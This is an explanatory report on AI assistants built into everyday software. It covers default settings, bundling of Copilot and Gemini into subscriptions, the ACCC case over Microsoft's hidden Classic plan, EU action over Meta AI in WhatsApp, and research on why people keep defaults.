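# AI assistants built into everyday software: defaults, usage targets and the costs to users

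## What it means to build an AI assistant into existing software

A built-in assistant is an AI that a company has added to a product people already used for something else, such as a word processor, phone, search engine or messaging app. Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Samsung have done this since 2023, and many people first learned of it when a new button appeared on a familiar screen. One of them, who had just bought a laptop, wrote to the helpdesk of Which?, the British consumer organisation, complaining of being "inundated with AI everywhere I go" and asking how to get rid of it. Morgan's *How to remove AI from your life* printed the letter in October 2026. Members most often ask Conor Houlihan, a helpdesk adviser quoted alongside the letter, to help them remove Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, from Word and the other Office programs.

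People write to a helpdesk when something annoys them, so the letter doesn't show how many Word users feel the same way. *How to Turn Off AI Tools*, from Consumer Reports, the American counterpart of Which?, acknowledges that some people welcome these tools and others find them intrusive. Both groups were given the tools without asking for them.

A built-in assistant can use the same technology as a chatbot such as ChatGPT on its own site. Both can run on a large language model, which is a program trained on a great deal of text to answer requests in ordinary language. But a person who goes to ChatGPT's site has already decided to use an assistant, and that one in particular, while a person who opens Word to write a letter has made neither decision. This distinction has recently become less clear. In November 2026 Microsoft put Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside Copilot (Constantin, 2026,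 *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*), so some people will now come to Word through the assistant. For people who already used Word, Copilot is still an addition to software they had before.

Software companies were building assistants into their products before language models existed. Office 97 included Clippy, an animated paperclip that appeared when someone typed "Dear" and offered to help with the letter. Steven Sinofsky, who ran the Office 97 design team, later said that Office had grown so complicated that every workplace relied on a resident expert, and Clippy was meant to fill that role. Office Watch's *Clippy at 30* (2026) lists what went wrong: Clippy interrupted people, gave canned answers, offered twenty-year veterans the same tips as beginners and was hard to switch off. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and later removed it. Language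 models have largely fixed the problem of canned answers. The other complaints are about how a company presents an assistant, so a better model does not resolve them.

### Defaults, entry points and inference

A default setting is the state a feature is in when the user has chosen nothing. A feature that is off by default is opt-in. One example is Recall, which saves snapshots of what a person does on certain Windows PCs so that they can search them later, although Morgan warns that people can easily agree to it during set-up without realising what it does. A feature that is on by default is opt-out. Apple used this approach for Apple Intelligence, the set of tools that summarise messages and edit writing on recent iPhones, which it turned on in software updates and which owners can turn off in the settings.

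Some features have no switch to turn them on or off. WhatsApp told the BBC that its assistant, Meta AI, was "entirely optional", meaning that nobody has to press its button. Critics objected that users can't remove it from the app. Both are true, and much of the dispute over built-in assistants comes from using "optional" to mean either that people can ignore a feature or that they can remove it.

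It also matters whose choice the default replaces. At work, the person who can opt out is often an administrator rather than the employee who sees the assistant on the screen.

An entry point is any button, menu item, key or search box that opens the assistant. A single assistant can have dozens.

Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. A company pays for training before release but for inference every time someone gets a reply, so the bill grows with use. Clippy ran on the customer's own PC and cost Microsoft almost nothing each time it appeared, whereas most of today's assistants do much of their work in the company's data centres. Meta told investors in October 2026 that its Muse model is "very compute-intensive to run", but predicted that cost efficiency would improve more than tenfold within a year.

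### The forms it takes

Companies insert assistants in several ways, and a single product may use more than one.

- A preinstalled app. Windows computers with the business version of Microsoft's Office programs automatically receive the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. The installation happens in the background, and Microsoft tells administrators that the app will show up in the Start menu as "a new entry point". Administrators can opt out beforehand. Customers based in the European Economic Area do not get the automatic installation.
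- A button. Google places a shortcut to Gemini, its assistant, just above the button for starting a chat in Google Messages. Ellis (2026), in *I hate having Gemini in Google Messages*, explains how to hide it.
- A shared search box. The bar at the top of WhatsApp, where people look for a contact or an old message, now carries the words "Ask Meta AI or Search".
- An automatic summary. Google's AI Overviews are answers written by a language model that appear above the ordinary search results.
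- A dedicated key. Since 2024 manufacturers have sold Windows laptops with a Copilot key, sometimes in the place of the right-hand Ctrl key or the key that opens the context menu.

These designs differ in how much a person must do before the model runs. An app, a button or a key requires a click or a press, which may be accidental. A shared search box puts the assistant in front of people who came to look for something else. AI Overviews require only a search, so the model runs whether or not the searcher wanted a written answer.

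Companies sometimes remove assistant features as well as add them. In March 2026 Microsoft promised to take unnecessary Copilot additions out of Notepad, Photos, Widgets and the Snipping Tool. In June it resumed automatic installation of the Copilot app, which it had paused. In September it announced that it would remove a Copilot shortcut from the chat list in Teams, its workplace messaging program. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft will remove the Copilot shortcut from the Teams chat list*, describes this removal as part of a wider clean-up.

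### Why companies do it

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Much of it went on data centres and the chips inside them. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, fell by 70% in a year to about $62 billion. Investors want a return, and they watch Copilot in particular for proof of solid revenue, according to reporting quoted in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

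Rob Helm, an analyst who has followed Microsoft for over 25 years, thinks this pressure reaches down to individual programs. Helm (2026), in *Windows 11 To Get a 2026 AI Tax Break*, describes an "AI tax" under which every Microsoft product group has had to give up money, engineers and screen space for AI features, because the company believes they help show investors a path to breaking even. This is an outsider's reading, and Helm cites no internal document for it. It also cannot be the whole explanation. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. A company that can rent out all its computing capacity does not need an AI button in Notepad to keep its data centres busy, so Microsoft presumably expects some other benefit from adding one.

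Companies build assistants into existing software partly for reach. A new chatbot company has to persuade each user to come, whereas Microsoft can put an assistant in front of Windows users with an update. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft admits Windows users experienced some challenges with the forced Copilot key* interprets the key as an attempt to use Windows' large user base to gain a lead in AI, and judges that it seems to have backfired. Companies also fear losing the users they have. Google would much rather people who want to ask a chatbot did so on Google. Its search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 19% in the first, and its parent, Alphabet, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day amid worries that AI was taking business from search.

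Developers also get usage data, which shows them what people ask, where they give up and what needs fixing. Kris Shrishak, an adviser on AI and privacy, told the BBC that Meta is looking for new sources of personal data and that the WhatsApp assistant "could be one such source". This is a conjecture about Meta's motive, but the company's own notice advises people not to share anything that they don't want the AI "to retain and use".

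The last reason is the one companies give in public, and it is stronger than their critics usually allow. Microsoft (2025), in a notice to administrators that it revised in June 2026, wrote that automatic installation "ensures users can easily discover and engage with productivity-enhancing features". The claim is that people cannot want a feature they have never come across. Economists use the term "experience good" for a product whose value buyers learn only by using it, and an assistant is an extreme case because what it can do depends on the task. Asking people in advance whether they want help with email reveals little, but they learn a lot from seeing a decent summary of a forty-message thread when they have to deal with it. A separate website is a poor place for that trial because they would have to copy the thread across first.

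If the assistant is off by default, the people with the most to gain from it may never find it. Enthusiasts explore settings menus, but a clerk who never learned how to build a spreadsheet formula, or someone writing to a landlord in a second language, probably does not. An opt-in default would then help those who need it least. Earlier features also support the companies' case for turning it on. Hardly anyone petitioned for spam filters or for spelling checkers that underline mistakes as people type, but plenty of people would now object to losing them. A lasting benefit of that kind outweighs a moment's irritation at an unfamiliar button.

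If the premise is right, the argument justifies introducing people to the assistant, but it gives much weaker support for what comes after. Inviting someone a second or third time after they have tried the assistant and turned it down needs another justification. So does a feature with no off switch, because the argument assumes that people will judge for themselves once they have tried it. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a given assistant is more like the spam filter or more like Clippy, which was also a sincere attempt to help people who had no expert nearby.

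### What it costs, and who pays

The most obvious cost to users is money. Microsoft raised the price of its Microsoft 365 subscription when it added Copilot, by around 30–40% in New Zealand according to a consumer adviser quoted in *Opting Out of Microsoft 365's Copilot AI* (Tsai, 2025). Built-in assistants also take up users' attention, which is harder to measure, when people have to close a panel, scroll past a summary or relearn a keyboard. Microsoft acknowledges in *Understand updates to the Copilot key on Windows devices* that the new key caused trouble for people who relied on the keys it replaced for shortcuts or for assistive technology such as screen readers, which read the display aloud for blind users.

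AI assistants create extra work for users, who have to check the answers. When a reporter for the BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off* asked Meta AI about the weather in Glasgow, it produced a detailed report in seconds with two links, but one was about Charing Cross railway station in London, not the Charing Cross in Glasgow. The mistake was harmless, but a user would have noticed it only by checking. Google prints "AI responses may include mistakes" in small grey type at the foot of its AI Overviews, an honest notice that leaves the checking to the reader.

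Users may also expose data they would otherwise have kept to themselves. WhatsApp messages between friends are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and recipient can read them, and the assistant does not change that. But Shrishak pointed out that in a conversation with the assistant, "one of the ends is Meta, not your friend".

The energy used by AI assistants affects everyone, including people who own none of the products they are built into. In *From “Surprise and Delight” to “Startle and Dismay”*, Raicu argues that users should have more control over AI features in products they already use, partly because of the power and water that data centres need.

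In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort through 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. It identified 575,000 about harm from AI. The model filed 45% of these under user frustration and 16% under invented or inaccurate output, with some posts in several categories, and 74,000 posts concerned privacy. These figures are only a rough guide to the costs people complain about. They cover AI tools of every kind, they are shares of complaints and not of users, and Reddit's users are younger, more male and more American than the public. In a check by hand, about three in ten flagged posts did not belong. Several of the researchers work at Google, which sells such tools. Still, complaints about everyday friction far outnumber those about dramatic harms, and companies can overlook such friction most easily.

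The reason is that the company's calculation leaves out users' time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automatic summary costs the company 0.1 cents to produce and brings in 0.2 cents. The company profits, so it shows the summary to everybody. A reader who has no use for it spends three seconds getting past it. If that reader's time is worth $20 an hour, the three seconds are worth about 1.7 cents, more than eight times what the summary brings in. If one reader in ten saves a full minute, worth about 33 cents, readers as a group still gain. If only one in fifty does, they lose, though the company makes the same profit.

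Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an external cost. Benefits can be external too, and a company that ignored both might build too little as easily as too much. But the company records the benefits more fully than the costs. It records when a reader who likes the summary clicks, returns and perhaps subscribes, but not the three seconds lost by a reader who scrolls past. Energy use is only partly an external cost, because the company pays its electricity bill but not for all the damage that generating the power may do to the climate or to people living nearby.

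The company can end up bearing external costs if users leave, but leaving is hard when a person's employer runs on Word or their whole family is on WhatsApp, so this tends to happen late. For example, the Copilot key began to replace other keys in 2024. *16 Big New Improvements Your Windows 11 PC Is Getting* (Loynds, 2026) describes the Windows update that lets people turn it back into a Ctrl or context menu key, which came in October 2026.

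## Bundling: when the assistant comes with the subscription

A company can quickly get an assistant to many people by adding it to a product they already pay for. Microsoft did this with its home subscriptions and Google with its plans for businesses, and both raised their prices at the same time. Whether customers got a fair deal depends on what the assistant is worth to them and on whether they could have kept the old product at the old price.

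### Bundling, tying, preinstallation and paid placement

Bundling means selling two products together at one price. Economists call a bundle mixed if the seller also offers at least one of the products separately, as a restaurant does with the dishes on a set menu, and pure if the seller does not.

Tying means making one product available only to those who also take another, so the test is whether customers can get the first product alone. Anyone who can buy Word without Copilot is not facing a tie, even if the seller makes that option hard to find. Free products can also be tied. WhatsApp and Meta AI are both free, but where Meta offers the assistant, nobody can get the app without it.

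European Union competition law forbids tying one product to another only if the seller dominates the market for the first product, the two products are separate, and the practice can shut out rivals. The European Commission applied this test to Microsoft in 2004, over the media player built into Windows, and a court upheld the decision in 2007. Microsoft had to offer a version of Windows without the player, but it could charge the same price for it, so PC makers had little reason to choose it and showed almost no interest.

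Preinstallation means putting a product on a device or in an app before the user has asked for it, regardless of its price. Microsoft's automatic installation of the Copilot app on business computers is an example.

Paid placement means that a product's maker pays another company for a good position on its phones, in its browser or in its shop. Google, for instance, shared revenue with the Australian phone companies Telstra and Optus under agreements that required every search access point on the Android devices they supplied to use Google's search engine. Google admitted breaking competition law, and the Federal Court of Australia imposed the A$55 million penalty that Google and the regulator had jointly proposed. A company that puts its own assistant into its own product pays no other company for the position, so Copilot in Word is not paid placement.

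### What bundling does for buyers and rivals

The economist George Stigler explained in 1963 why film distributors sold films in packages, and the same reasoning applies to office software. Suppose an accountant would pay $100 for a spreadsheet and $40 for a word processor, while a novelist would pay $40 for the spreadsheet and $100 for the word processor. A seller who prices the programs separately earns the most by charging $100 for each. Each customer then buys one program, and the seller takes $200. If the seller instead offers both programs together for $140, both customers buy, the seller takes $280, and each customer gets a program they would otherwise have gone without. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to supply, so the seller has no reason to withhold it.

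This works because the customers' tastes run in opposite directions and because copies are nearly free. An assistant fits this pattern less well. People who have no use for Copilot don't usually value Word more than other customers do. Each answer also adds to the company's inference costs, though a subscriber who never asks for one adds very little.

Bundling also lowers selling costs. To sell an assistant separately, a company has to advertise it, explain it and persuade each customer to make a second purchase. In a workplace, somebody must also decide which employees should get a licence, and may choose badly. Including the assistant in the plan removes these steps and reaches people who would never have paid for a product they could judge only by using it.

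But some buyers pay for an assistant they do not want. Bundling also makes it harder for rivals to compete, and can do so even when their products are better. Suppose a subscriber would get $60 of value a year from an independent writing assistant and $45 from the built-in one. If each cost $40 a year, she would buy the independent one. Once the built-in assistant comes with a subscription she needs anyway, the independent one adds only $15 of value for its $40, so she does not buy it. Companies that sold separate spelling checkers lost customers in the same way, and few people miss them. But what a spelling checker should do was more or less settled before large companies built it into their software, whereas assistants are still changing every few months.

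Bundling also makes it harder for the seller and everyone else to judge the assistant. People who buy an assistant separately expect it to be worth the money, but sales of a subscription that includes one don't show whether customers expect that.

### The Australian case against Microsoft

On 31 October 2024 Microsoft announced that it was adding Copilot to its home subscriptions in Australia, Microsoft 365 Personal and Family. The price of the Personal plan would rise from A$109 to A$159 a year, or from A$11 to A$16 a month. The Family plan would rise from A$139 to A$179 a year, or from A$14 to A$18 a month. Existing subscribers would pay the new price at their next renewal.

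A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to the Federal Court, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers over what their choices were. The case is not about whether Microsoft may bundle an assistant with Word, since Australian consumer law lets a company do that and set its own price.

Microsoft told subscribers about the change through a blog post and two emails. In the first email, sent at least 30 days before renewal, it explained that the price would rise and that the plan included AI features. It sent the second a week before renewal. In an example the ACCC gives, a person who bought a Personal plan on 19 April 2024 received the first email on 9 January 2025 and the second in mid-April. Microsoft told the subscriber in the second email that it would charge A$159 unless they cancelled. The plan renewed on 19 April at that price.

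This subscriber could have kept paying A$109 by switching to Microsoft's Classic plan, which kept the existing programs and left out Copilot. To find it, a subscriber had to go to the subscriptions section of their Microsoft account and select "Cancel subscription", which led to a page with the offer. Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the ACCC, pointed out that people depend on the Office programs and have few substitutes for the package, so not many would cancel lightly. The subscription also includes cloud storage, which may hold years of a family's photographs. The ACCC learned of the Classic plan partly from consumers who had found it while cancelling, and it also drew on Reddit discussions.

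The argument in the ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), the document that sets out its claim, runs as follows:

1. Microsoft told subscribers whose plans renewed automatically that they would get Copilot and pay more unless they cancelled.
2. Throughout this time Microsoft also offered those subscribers the Classic plan, with no Copilot and no price rise.
3. Microsoft did not mention Classic in the blog post, in either email or on the web pages where it sold the plans. It showed the plan only to people who had started to cancel.
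4. Subscribers who received messages about their options would reasonably expect Microsoft to include this one. By leaving it out, Microsoft implied that it did not exist.
5. Microsoft therefore gave three false impressions: that people had to accept Copilot to keep their subscription, that they had to pay the higher price, and that their only other choice was to cancel.
6. Many people would have switched to Classic if they had known about it, and each of them lost the difference in price.

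The ACCC also alleges that Microsoft hid the plan deliberately, to increase uptake of an assistant that it knew many consumers were sceptical about. The ACCC can win without proving this, because conduct can be misleading under Australian law even if it was unintentional. Proof would matter more to the size of the penalty. The maximum for each breach is the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit Microsoft gained. If the benefit can't be determined, a share of turnover replaces the second figure. If all 2.7 million subscribers renewed on annual plans at the new prices, they paid between A$108 million and A$135 million extra in a year.

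Microsoft (2025) apologised ten days after the ACCC filed its case. It wrote that "we could have been clearer" with all subscribers about Classic, the plan without AI, not only with those who chose to cancel, and that it had fallen short of its standards. It emailed subscribers about Classic and offered to refund the price difference from their first renewal after 30 November 2024 if they switched by 31 December 2025. Because the refund was opt-in, subscribers who missed the email or put off dealing with it until January stayed on the more expensive plan and got no refund.

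Microsoft has taken a firmer line in court. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an account of the defence by the Australian law firm Maddocks, reports that Microsoft accepts the price rises, the wording of the messages and their omission of Classic. Microsoft therefore concedes the facts in the third premise, at least for the blog post and emails, but disputes what Classic was and what subscribers were entitled to expect.

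Microsoft argues first that software subscribers expect the product to change, because delivering the latest innovations is "the essence of a subscription software model". It describes Copilot as a brand covering many features that continue to develop, and denies that it is a separate AI product inserted into the package. It also says these were the first price rises since it launched the plans in Australia more than ten years earlier, apart from currency adjustments.

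Microsoft's second argument is that Classic was a "retention offer", a concession to customers who were leaving. Classic would not receive further AI updates, and Microsoft planned to discontinue it eventually. Companies do not normally advertise discounts for departing customers to everyone else, and Microsoft says the cancellation page was the proper place for this one. It also points to subscription-management links in the emails, and to a blog post and support article from January 2025 that did mention Classic. Finally, it says its Australian subsidiary was only a reseller and should not be liable for messages the American parent wrote.

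Maddocks thinks Microsoft will struggle. Australian courts consider the overall impression a message leaves on an ordinary reader, and a list of choices that omits the cheapest can be a misleading half-truth. The argument about subscriptions explains why Microsoft added Copilot, but not why it left Classic out of the emails.

The retention argument is better than this suggests, because phone companies and newspapers make such offers all the time and few people think they lie by not mentioning them. But those companies usually offer a departing customer a special price, whereas Microsoft was offering the plan the subscriber already had, at the same price. Whether they can keep their current plan is one of the first things subscribers would want to know when they learn that it is about to change. The January blog post does not help Microsoft much, because few of the people who received an email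 are likely to have read the post, and Microsoft kept sending emails that did not mention Classic for months after publishing it. The apology also weakens the retention argument, because if the cancellation page was the right place for the offer, it is hard to see what Microsoft could have been clearer about.

Microsoft had filed its defence by July 2026, and there is no judgment yet.

Regulators elsewhere have reacted differently to the same change. Microsoft extended it to most of its 84 million home subscribers in January 2025, according to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes*. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in Britain an annual Personal plan with Copilot costs £84.99 and Classic costs £59.99. On 27 July 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation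 into whether Microsoft's messages before renewal were misleading. Its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), records no finding so far and promises an update by the end of the year. New Zealand's Commerce Commission declined to investigate a complaint about the same practice from Consumer NZ, a consumer organisation.

### What it costs to hide the cheaper plan

Three imaginary subscribers show who gains and who loses. Each values the office programs at A$170 a year. The first values the assistant at nothing, the second at A$20 and the third at A$80. The plan with Copilot costs A$159 and Classic costs A$109. A subscriber's gain is the value of their plan to them minus its price.

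| Subscriber | Value of assistant | Gain with Classic hidden | Gain with Classic visible | Loss from hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A$0 | A$11 | A$61, on Classic | A$50 |
| Second | A$20 | A$31 | A$61, on Classic | A$30 |
| Third | A$80 | A$91 | A$91, with Copilot | A$0 |

If Classic is hidden, all three renew and pay the extra A$50 each, or A$150 in total, because even the first still gets slightly more from the programs than they cost. Only the third pays the extra if Classic is visible. The other two switch to Classic and are A$80 better off between them.

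Microsoft gains A$100 by hiding the Classic plan, which is A$20 more than the subscribers lose. The difference is the value that the second subscriber gets from an assistant she would not have paid A$50 for. If Microsoft can serve her for less than A$20 a year, and the first subscriber never uses the assistant, then hiding Classic leaves the four parties slightly better off in total. This is the economic case for bundling. But the two subscribers who together lose A$80 never agreed to the arrangement. Microsoft could have sold the assistant to the second subscriber openly for less than A$20, though it would then have had to charge the third less as well.

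The ACCC would put the loss at A$100 because it counts the whole price difference for everyone who would have switched. This loss is simpler to prove in court because nobody has to establish what Copilot was worth to each person.

A fourth subscriber, who values the programs at only A$130, would refuse to pay A$159. He would start to cancel, find Classic and keep his subscription for A$109. The cheaper plan therefore reaches the people who need Word least, because those who cannot do without it never start to cancel. Retention offers are meant to work this way, so the example supports Microsoft's description of Classic. It also shows why the arrangement was profitable. How real subscribers fared depends on how many of them resemble the third subscriber, which the court may have to estimate if it orders compensation.

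Turning Copilot off would not have lowered the first subscriber's price. In January 2025, Microsoft added a setting to disable the assistant, but subscribers who used it and stayed on the same plan still paid A$159.

### Gemini in Google Workspace

In January 2025 Google made a similar change to the business plans of Workspace, its package of Gmail, Docs and other office programs. Until then, companies that wanted Gemini in those programs bought an add-on, and the cheaper of its two versions cost $20 per user per month. Google stopped selling the add-on, included Gemini in the Business and Enterprise plans and raised their prices. Business Standard, a middle plan, went from $12 to $14 per user per month on an annual contract. Existing customers began moving to the new prices in March 2025.

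This was a pure bundle, and so also a tie. A business could not keep paying $12 for Business Standard without Gemini. An administrator can turn Gemini features off, but that does not lower the price. The ACCC's complaint that Microsoft hid a cheaper version does not apply to Google, because Google did not offer one.

Customers who had bought the add-on now paid $14 instead of $32, while everyone else paid $2 more. Google's revenue from a given set of users would fall only if more than one in ten of them had been buying the add-on, because a $2 increase across ten users makes up for the loss of one $20 add-on. So Google may have earned more from the change even without attracting new customers.

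For most offices $2 a month is a low price. An employee whose time costs $20 an hour needs to save only six minutes a month to justify it. Workspace is probably the best example of bundling doing what its defenders promise, since it gave many more workers access to an assistant that few businesses would buy at $20. Businesses that didn't want the assistant still pay $24 a year for each employee, or $12,000 a year for a firm of 500 people.

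Google made the change for its own commercial reasons, not because of a regulator's ruling. Britain's CMA is now examining Microsoft's business software more closely. It must decide by February 2027 whether Microsoft has "strategic market status", which would allow the CMA to set rules for the company's conduct. According to *Getting down to business*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, the inquiry covers Copilot features that work with the Office programs, but only as Microsoft supplies them to businesses and public bodies.

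### Meta AI in WhatsApp

Meta AI is free to WhatsApp users, so the Italian Competition Authority (2025) examined its preinstallation rather than a bundle price. The authority opened an investigation in July 2025 because Meta had added the assistant to WhatsApp that March without any request from users, placing it prominently and inside the search bar. It suspected that Meta was using its dominance in messaging to move its customers into the new market for assistants instead of competing for them on merit. It also feared that users would become dependent on Meta AI, since its answers may grow more useful as it accumulates information about them.

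Soon afterwards Meta created a more urgent problem for regulators by moving to shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp. Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface that Meta provides for businesses, and makers of rival assistants had been using it to let people chat with ChatGPT or smaller services such as Luzia inside the app. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced terms that would ban general-purpose assistants from the interface, with full effect from 15 January 2026, leaving only Meta AI. This refusal of access differs from preinstallation, which by itself gives a company's assistant a head start but still lets people choose another one in the same place.

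In November, the Italian Competition Authority widened its case to cover the new terms, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called the fee economically unsustainable for competitors but did not give a figure (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

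On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that such an order requires an infringement "at first sight" and a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition before the investigation ends. The Commission has therefore not found that Meta broke the law. It had not used this power since 2019. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, justifies the order on the grounds that the market could tip towards one company before an ordinary investigation was over, and that Meta need only go back to what it had been doing by choice until January.

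Meta said it would appeal. It complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The complaint has some merit. Such orders may also make companies wary of opening a service to outsiders, if they expect regulators to stop them from closing it or charging for it later. But the order lasts only until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, and without it a small company that had built its service inside WhatsApp might not have survived that long.

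The Commission has since published the full decision. *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* (MLex) reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The first argument is plausible for OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users on its own site and app, but much less so for an unknown start-up. The main investigation is still open and has no deadline.

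The Italian competition authority made no final finding on the question with which it began, whether Meta could lawfully put its assistant into WhatsApp without asking. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a commentary on competition law, had considered that part of the case "fairly clear cut". The authority closed the case in June 2026 because the Commission had extended its own proceedings to Italy and the authority had lost its jurisdiction, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*, a news agency report. The Commission's order lets people in Europe reach a rival assistant through WhatsApp, but it does not remove Meta AI from the search bar.

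### AI apps in the Google search remedies

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, in part by paying companies such as Apple and Samsung to make its search engine the default. Google spent more than $26 billion on such payments in 2021 because many people stay with whatever search engine their device comes with.

Gemini played no part in that violation. But by the time Mehta decided on remedies, Google had begun paying Samsung to preinstall the Gemini app on its phones, and the government argued that Google could secure the market for assistants by the same method it had used for search. Mehta largely accepted this concern. In September 2025 he barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini, Search, Chrome or the older Google Assistant. Google also may not require phone makers to carry Gemini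 in order to get the Play Store, where Android users download most of their apps. Such a tie would be strong because a phone without the Play Store is very hard to sell in the United States.

Mehta let the payments continue, so Google may still pay Samsung to put Gemini on a phone, provided that Samsung remains free to install a competitor's assistant too. He reasoned that a ban would hurt the phone makers and browser companies that rely on the money, and that new AI companies were already giving Google more competition than older search engines had. He also declined to make Google sell Chrome. His final judgment, in December 2025, limited default agreements to one year so that rivals can bid for the position every year. This gives well-funded AI companies a chance to make Samsung an offer, but does little for small ones, which probably cannot outbid Google.

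The judgment restricts Google's deals with other companies but leaves it free to add Gemini to its own products, including Gmail and Google Messages. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own appeal in February. While its appeal went ahead, Google asked the court to delay the requirements that it share search data with competitors, but not the limits on distribution deals.

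## Default settings: what leaving a feature on does and does not show

Google paid to be the default because people tend to leave defaults alone, and a company that turns on its own assistant benefits from the same habit. The company can then point out that people can turn the feature off and that few do. Whether this is evidence that people want the feature depends on why they leave it on.

### Why defaults stick

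Changing a setting takes effort. Someone who dislikes message summaries has to learn that a switch exists, find it in the menus and hope it does what its label says. If the summaries are only a slight nuisance, it is sensible to leave them on.

People also take a default as advice. The owner of a new phone may assume that the manufacturer turned a feature on because most owners like it. A default influences the owner in this way only as far as the owner trusts the manufacturer. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, describe an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who doubted the motives of whoever had set them.

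People also judge alternatives against what they already have, and giving something up tends to feel worse than never having had it. After a month of suggested replies, turning them off can feel like a loss, even to someone who would never have looked for them.

Finally, many people never think about the setting. From outside, they look the same as people who decided that changing it wasn't worth the effort. The feature can't be much of a nuisance to people who made that decision, but it may be a large one to people who never considered the setting.

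### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice, covering 73,675 people and areas such as health, purchases and the environment. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points, so if 30% of people say yes when they have to opt in, roughly 57% end up with the option when they have to opt out. Publication bias does not seem to have inflated the average. If anything, the missing studies found larger effects.

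The default clearly raised uptake in 46 of the comparisons, made no clear difference in ten, and lowered uptake in two. Chance explains only about 2% of the variation in results. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than other choices, which suggests that they matter a good deal for software. But nobody could use the 27-point average to predict how a default will affect uptake of a particular AI feature.

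Two trained raters also judged how strongly each study's design would trigger each mechanism. Defaults that looked like a recommendation or like the present state had larger effects. Surprisingly, defaults that saved people effort did not, but we can probably infer little about software from this, because real designers vary how hard it is to switch and few of the studies did. Chile used to let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. A software company can likewise put a switch on the first screen or four menus down.

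A software setting also differs from a box on a form because people live with it for months. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found across four experiments that defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. Users of a built-in assistant have as long as they want, but this helps the companies' case only for users who spend some of that time thinking about the setting.

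### A two-month experiment with search engines

For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American desktop users in March and April 2024, who installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The results cover the 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months. Nearly all of them used Google, and the researchers randomly assigned these Google users to four groups.

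The control group received unrelated instructions about bookmarks. The second group had to choose a default search engine and then followed detailed instructions for setting it. The third group could earn $10 by making Bing, Microsoft's search engine, their default for two days. The researchers then gave them no further instructions about their default. The fourth group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose a default in the same way as the second group. The table shows how much each group, including people who declined the money, was using Bing towards the end of the experiment.

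| Treatment of Google users | Bing's share of their searches |
|---|---|
| Control | About 1% |
| Asked to choose a default | 2.5% |
| Paid to use Bing for two weeks, then asked to choose | 22% |
| Paid to make Bing the default for two days, then left alone | 40% |

Hardly anyone chose Bing when asked which search engine they wanted. But when people were offered money to make Bing their default for two days, and were not asked again, it ended up with 40% of searches. Its share was much lower when people were offered money to use it for two weeks and then asked to choose. Part of that gap arises because more people accepted the two-day offer. Among those who accepted either offer, Bing's share was 46% if they were not asked again and 35% if they were.

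The researchers later asked a random sample of the people who had kept Bing as their default after the two-day offer why they had kept it. About 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing. Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to the results and estimated that the burden of switching was negligible, but that about 34% of users never paid attention to the choice.

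People may well be even less likely to change the default settings for AI features. Everyone who accepted the two-day offer had opened the relevant settings page only two days earlier, so they knew the switch existed and where to find it, whereas many people with a built-in assistant have never seen the equivalent page.

However, Bing and Google are similar, and many participants hardly cared which they used. A $1 payment was enough to give Bing 31% of searches for two weeks. An assistant that interrupts people as they type is harder to overlook than a slightly different page of results, so more of the people who dislike it would presumably turn it off. The participants were also paid survey-takers, younger and better educated than the average American, and only 136 of them were in the two-day group. The experiment is good evidence that people keep defaults they don't want, but it doesn't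 show what percentage of Copilot or Gemini users do so.

### The argument from leaving it on

Set out in full, the argument that people must want a feature they haven't turned off runs as follows:

1. The feature is on.
2. People can turn it off.
3. Few of them do.
4. People turn off features they do not want.
5. Therefore most people want it.

People who make this argument usually don't state step 4, although the conclusion depends on it. The other steps are also weaker than they look.

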